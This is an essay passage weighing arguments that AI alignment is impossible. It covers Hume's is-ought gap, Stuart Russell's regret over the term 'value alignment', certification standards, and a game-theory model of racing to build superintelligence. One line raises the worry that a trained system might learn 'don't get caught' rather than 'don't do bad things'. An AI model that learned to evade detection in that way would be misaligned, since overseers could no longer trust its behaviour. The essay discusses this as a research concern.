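1. An AI could acquire morality only by reasoning its way to it or by training.
2. Reasoning can't get from facts about how the world is to conclusions that move anyone to act well, unless the reasoner already has something like sympathy.
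3. Training provides finitely many examples, and infinitely many principles fit them.
4. So neither reasoning nor training can make an AI moral.

Premise 2 comes from the philosopher David Hume and is a good reason not to expect intelligence alone to make a system kind. But it doesn't show that a machine can't start out with sympathy. Byrnes wants to write something like sympathy into the reward function. This would count as training under premise 1, but the builders would have chosen what the learner finds rewarding.

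Premise 3 is the point Arvan relied on, and the essay makes the same leap from the lack of a guarantee to impossibility. It is worrying that a system might learn "don't get caught" instead of "don't do bad things". But a principle that protects Phoenix and lets Tucson be paved over is as arbitrary as a change of behaviour on a particular date. The essay itself points out that moral teaching eventually works on most children, although infinitely many principles also fit what they are taught.

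Other philosophical arguments are narrower. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) argues that optimising towards a fixed statement or model of values can't by itself produce robust alignment, because of Hume's gap, conflicts between values and the difficulty of foreseeing new situations. This claim is more plausible, and it leaves room for systems that keep accepting correction. *Is AI Alignment Possible?* (Vinding, 2018) argues that nobody can solve the problem "with any precision", even in principle, partly because people's values differ. But a value function can be imprecise and still safe enough.

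### Why Russell regrets the word "alignment"

In October 2026, news outlets reported that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, thinks aligning AI with human goals may be impossible. He had spoken to the technology publication The Information after OpenAI shelved a model over safety concerns. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said he first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it because it makes people think the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he called unattainable.

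He criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a person states an objective and the machine pursues it. This works for a laboratory robot that is asked to do nothing harder than fetch a visitor from the lift, because people can foresee nearly everything it might do. It fails for a powerful system in the outside world, as it did for King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, including his food and his family.

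Russell rejects complete knowledge of human values as a target, but he isn't saying that safe AI is impossible. He has long argued instead for machines that are uncertain about what people want, as in assistance games. ERR's *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster, reports that he still recommends a framework in which an AI is never completely certain of its goal.

### Who has to prove what

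The claim that safe AI is possible and the claim that it is impossible both need support, and a lack of proof for one doesn't establish the other. The impossibility claim is ambitious because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, it covers every approach that anyone will ever think of, and one counterexample would refute it.

Deciding whether to build a system is different, because the people who would suffer from a mistake are mostly not the ones making the decision. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a safe system would do good. Building the system is then worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. Being 96% sure that safe values are achievable falls far short of that standard, and the decision depends on whether this particular system has them, not just on whether they are achievable.

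Russell says in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that developers must prove that their system is safe and benefits people. In his remarks to The Information, he called for governments to certify models before release, as they do passenger aircraft. He admits that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft.

This needn't mean demanding certainty. Aviation regulators want the probability of a catastrophic failure in an aircraft's systems to be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so manufacturers test its parts and analyze how they could fail together. Nobody can yet do that analysis for AI. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports Russell as saying that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million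 a year, and that AI companies miss this standard by a factor of 10 to 50 million. That range can't be right as reported, because a probability can't exceed 1 and so can't be more than 10 million times the limit. But a 10% risk in one year would still be a million times too high.

The best objection is that delay does harm too. If AI would cure diseases, people will die while developers collect evidence, and a less careful developer may not wait. That is a reason to set an achievable standard and apply it to everyone, rather than to let developers go ahead because nobody has proved they will fail.

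Governments have mostly not required such evidence. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman reports Russell's account of a chief executive who expects governments to act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl and considers that the best case. Russell also told Gilman that the White House had begun to discuss an approval system like the one for medicines, a discussion that would have been unthinkable six months earlier.

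### What a real impossibility proof would change

The proof's effect on research would depend on which sense of "achievable" it ruled out. If no safe enough value function existed for a useful general system, trying to specify or install one would be pointless, and researchers could turn to narrower systems or to preventing anyone from building general ones. If the proof ruled out only verification, they could look for designs it didn't cover. A law requiring developers to verify their systems would in effect ban the designs to which the proof applied.

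Christiano calls such a result "a second kind of 'victory condition'" for his work, because it might show which extra assumptions any successful method needs. Impossibility results have done this in other fields. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no fixed rules can guarantee that computers will reach agreement if there is no limit on how long messages take and even one computer might crash. Networks of computers now routinely reach agreement by using time limits or random choices.

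For policy, a proof could remove a reason to race. Suppose two companies could each gain 100 by being the first to build a safe superintelligence, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 100, whoever caused it. If there is a 70% chance that the system will be safe and both companies race on equal terms, each expects

0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5.

A company that stays out while the other builds has an expected payoff of −30. If the other stays out, building is worth 40 and staying out is worth 0. Each company therefore does better by building, regardless of what the other does. If there were a proof that no such system can be safe, building would gain a company nothing if its rival also built, and would lower its expected payoff by 100 if its rival stayed out.

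The companies would have to accept the proof, which might take years. But in this example an agreement to stop can hold without a proof. Once both companies think the chance of a safe system is below 50%, building alone has a negative expected value, so neither wants to break the agreement as long as it trusts the other to keep it. Gilman reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else did.
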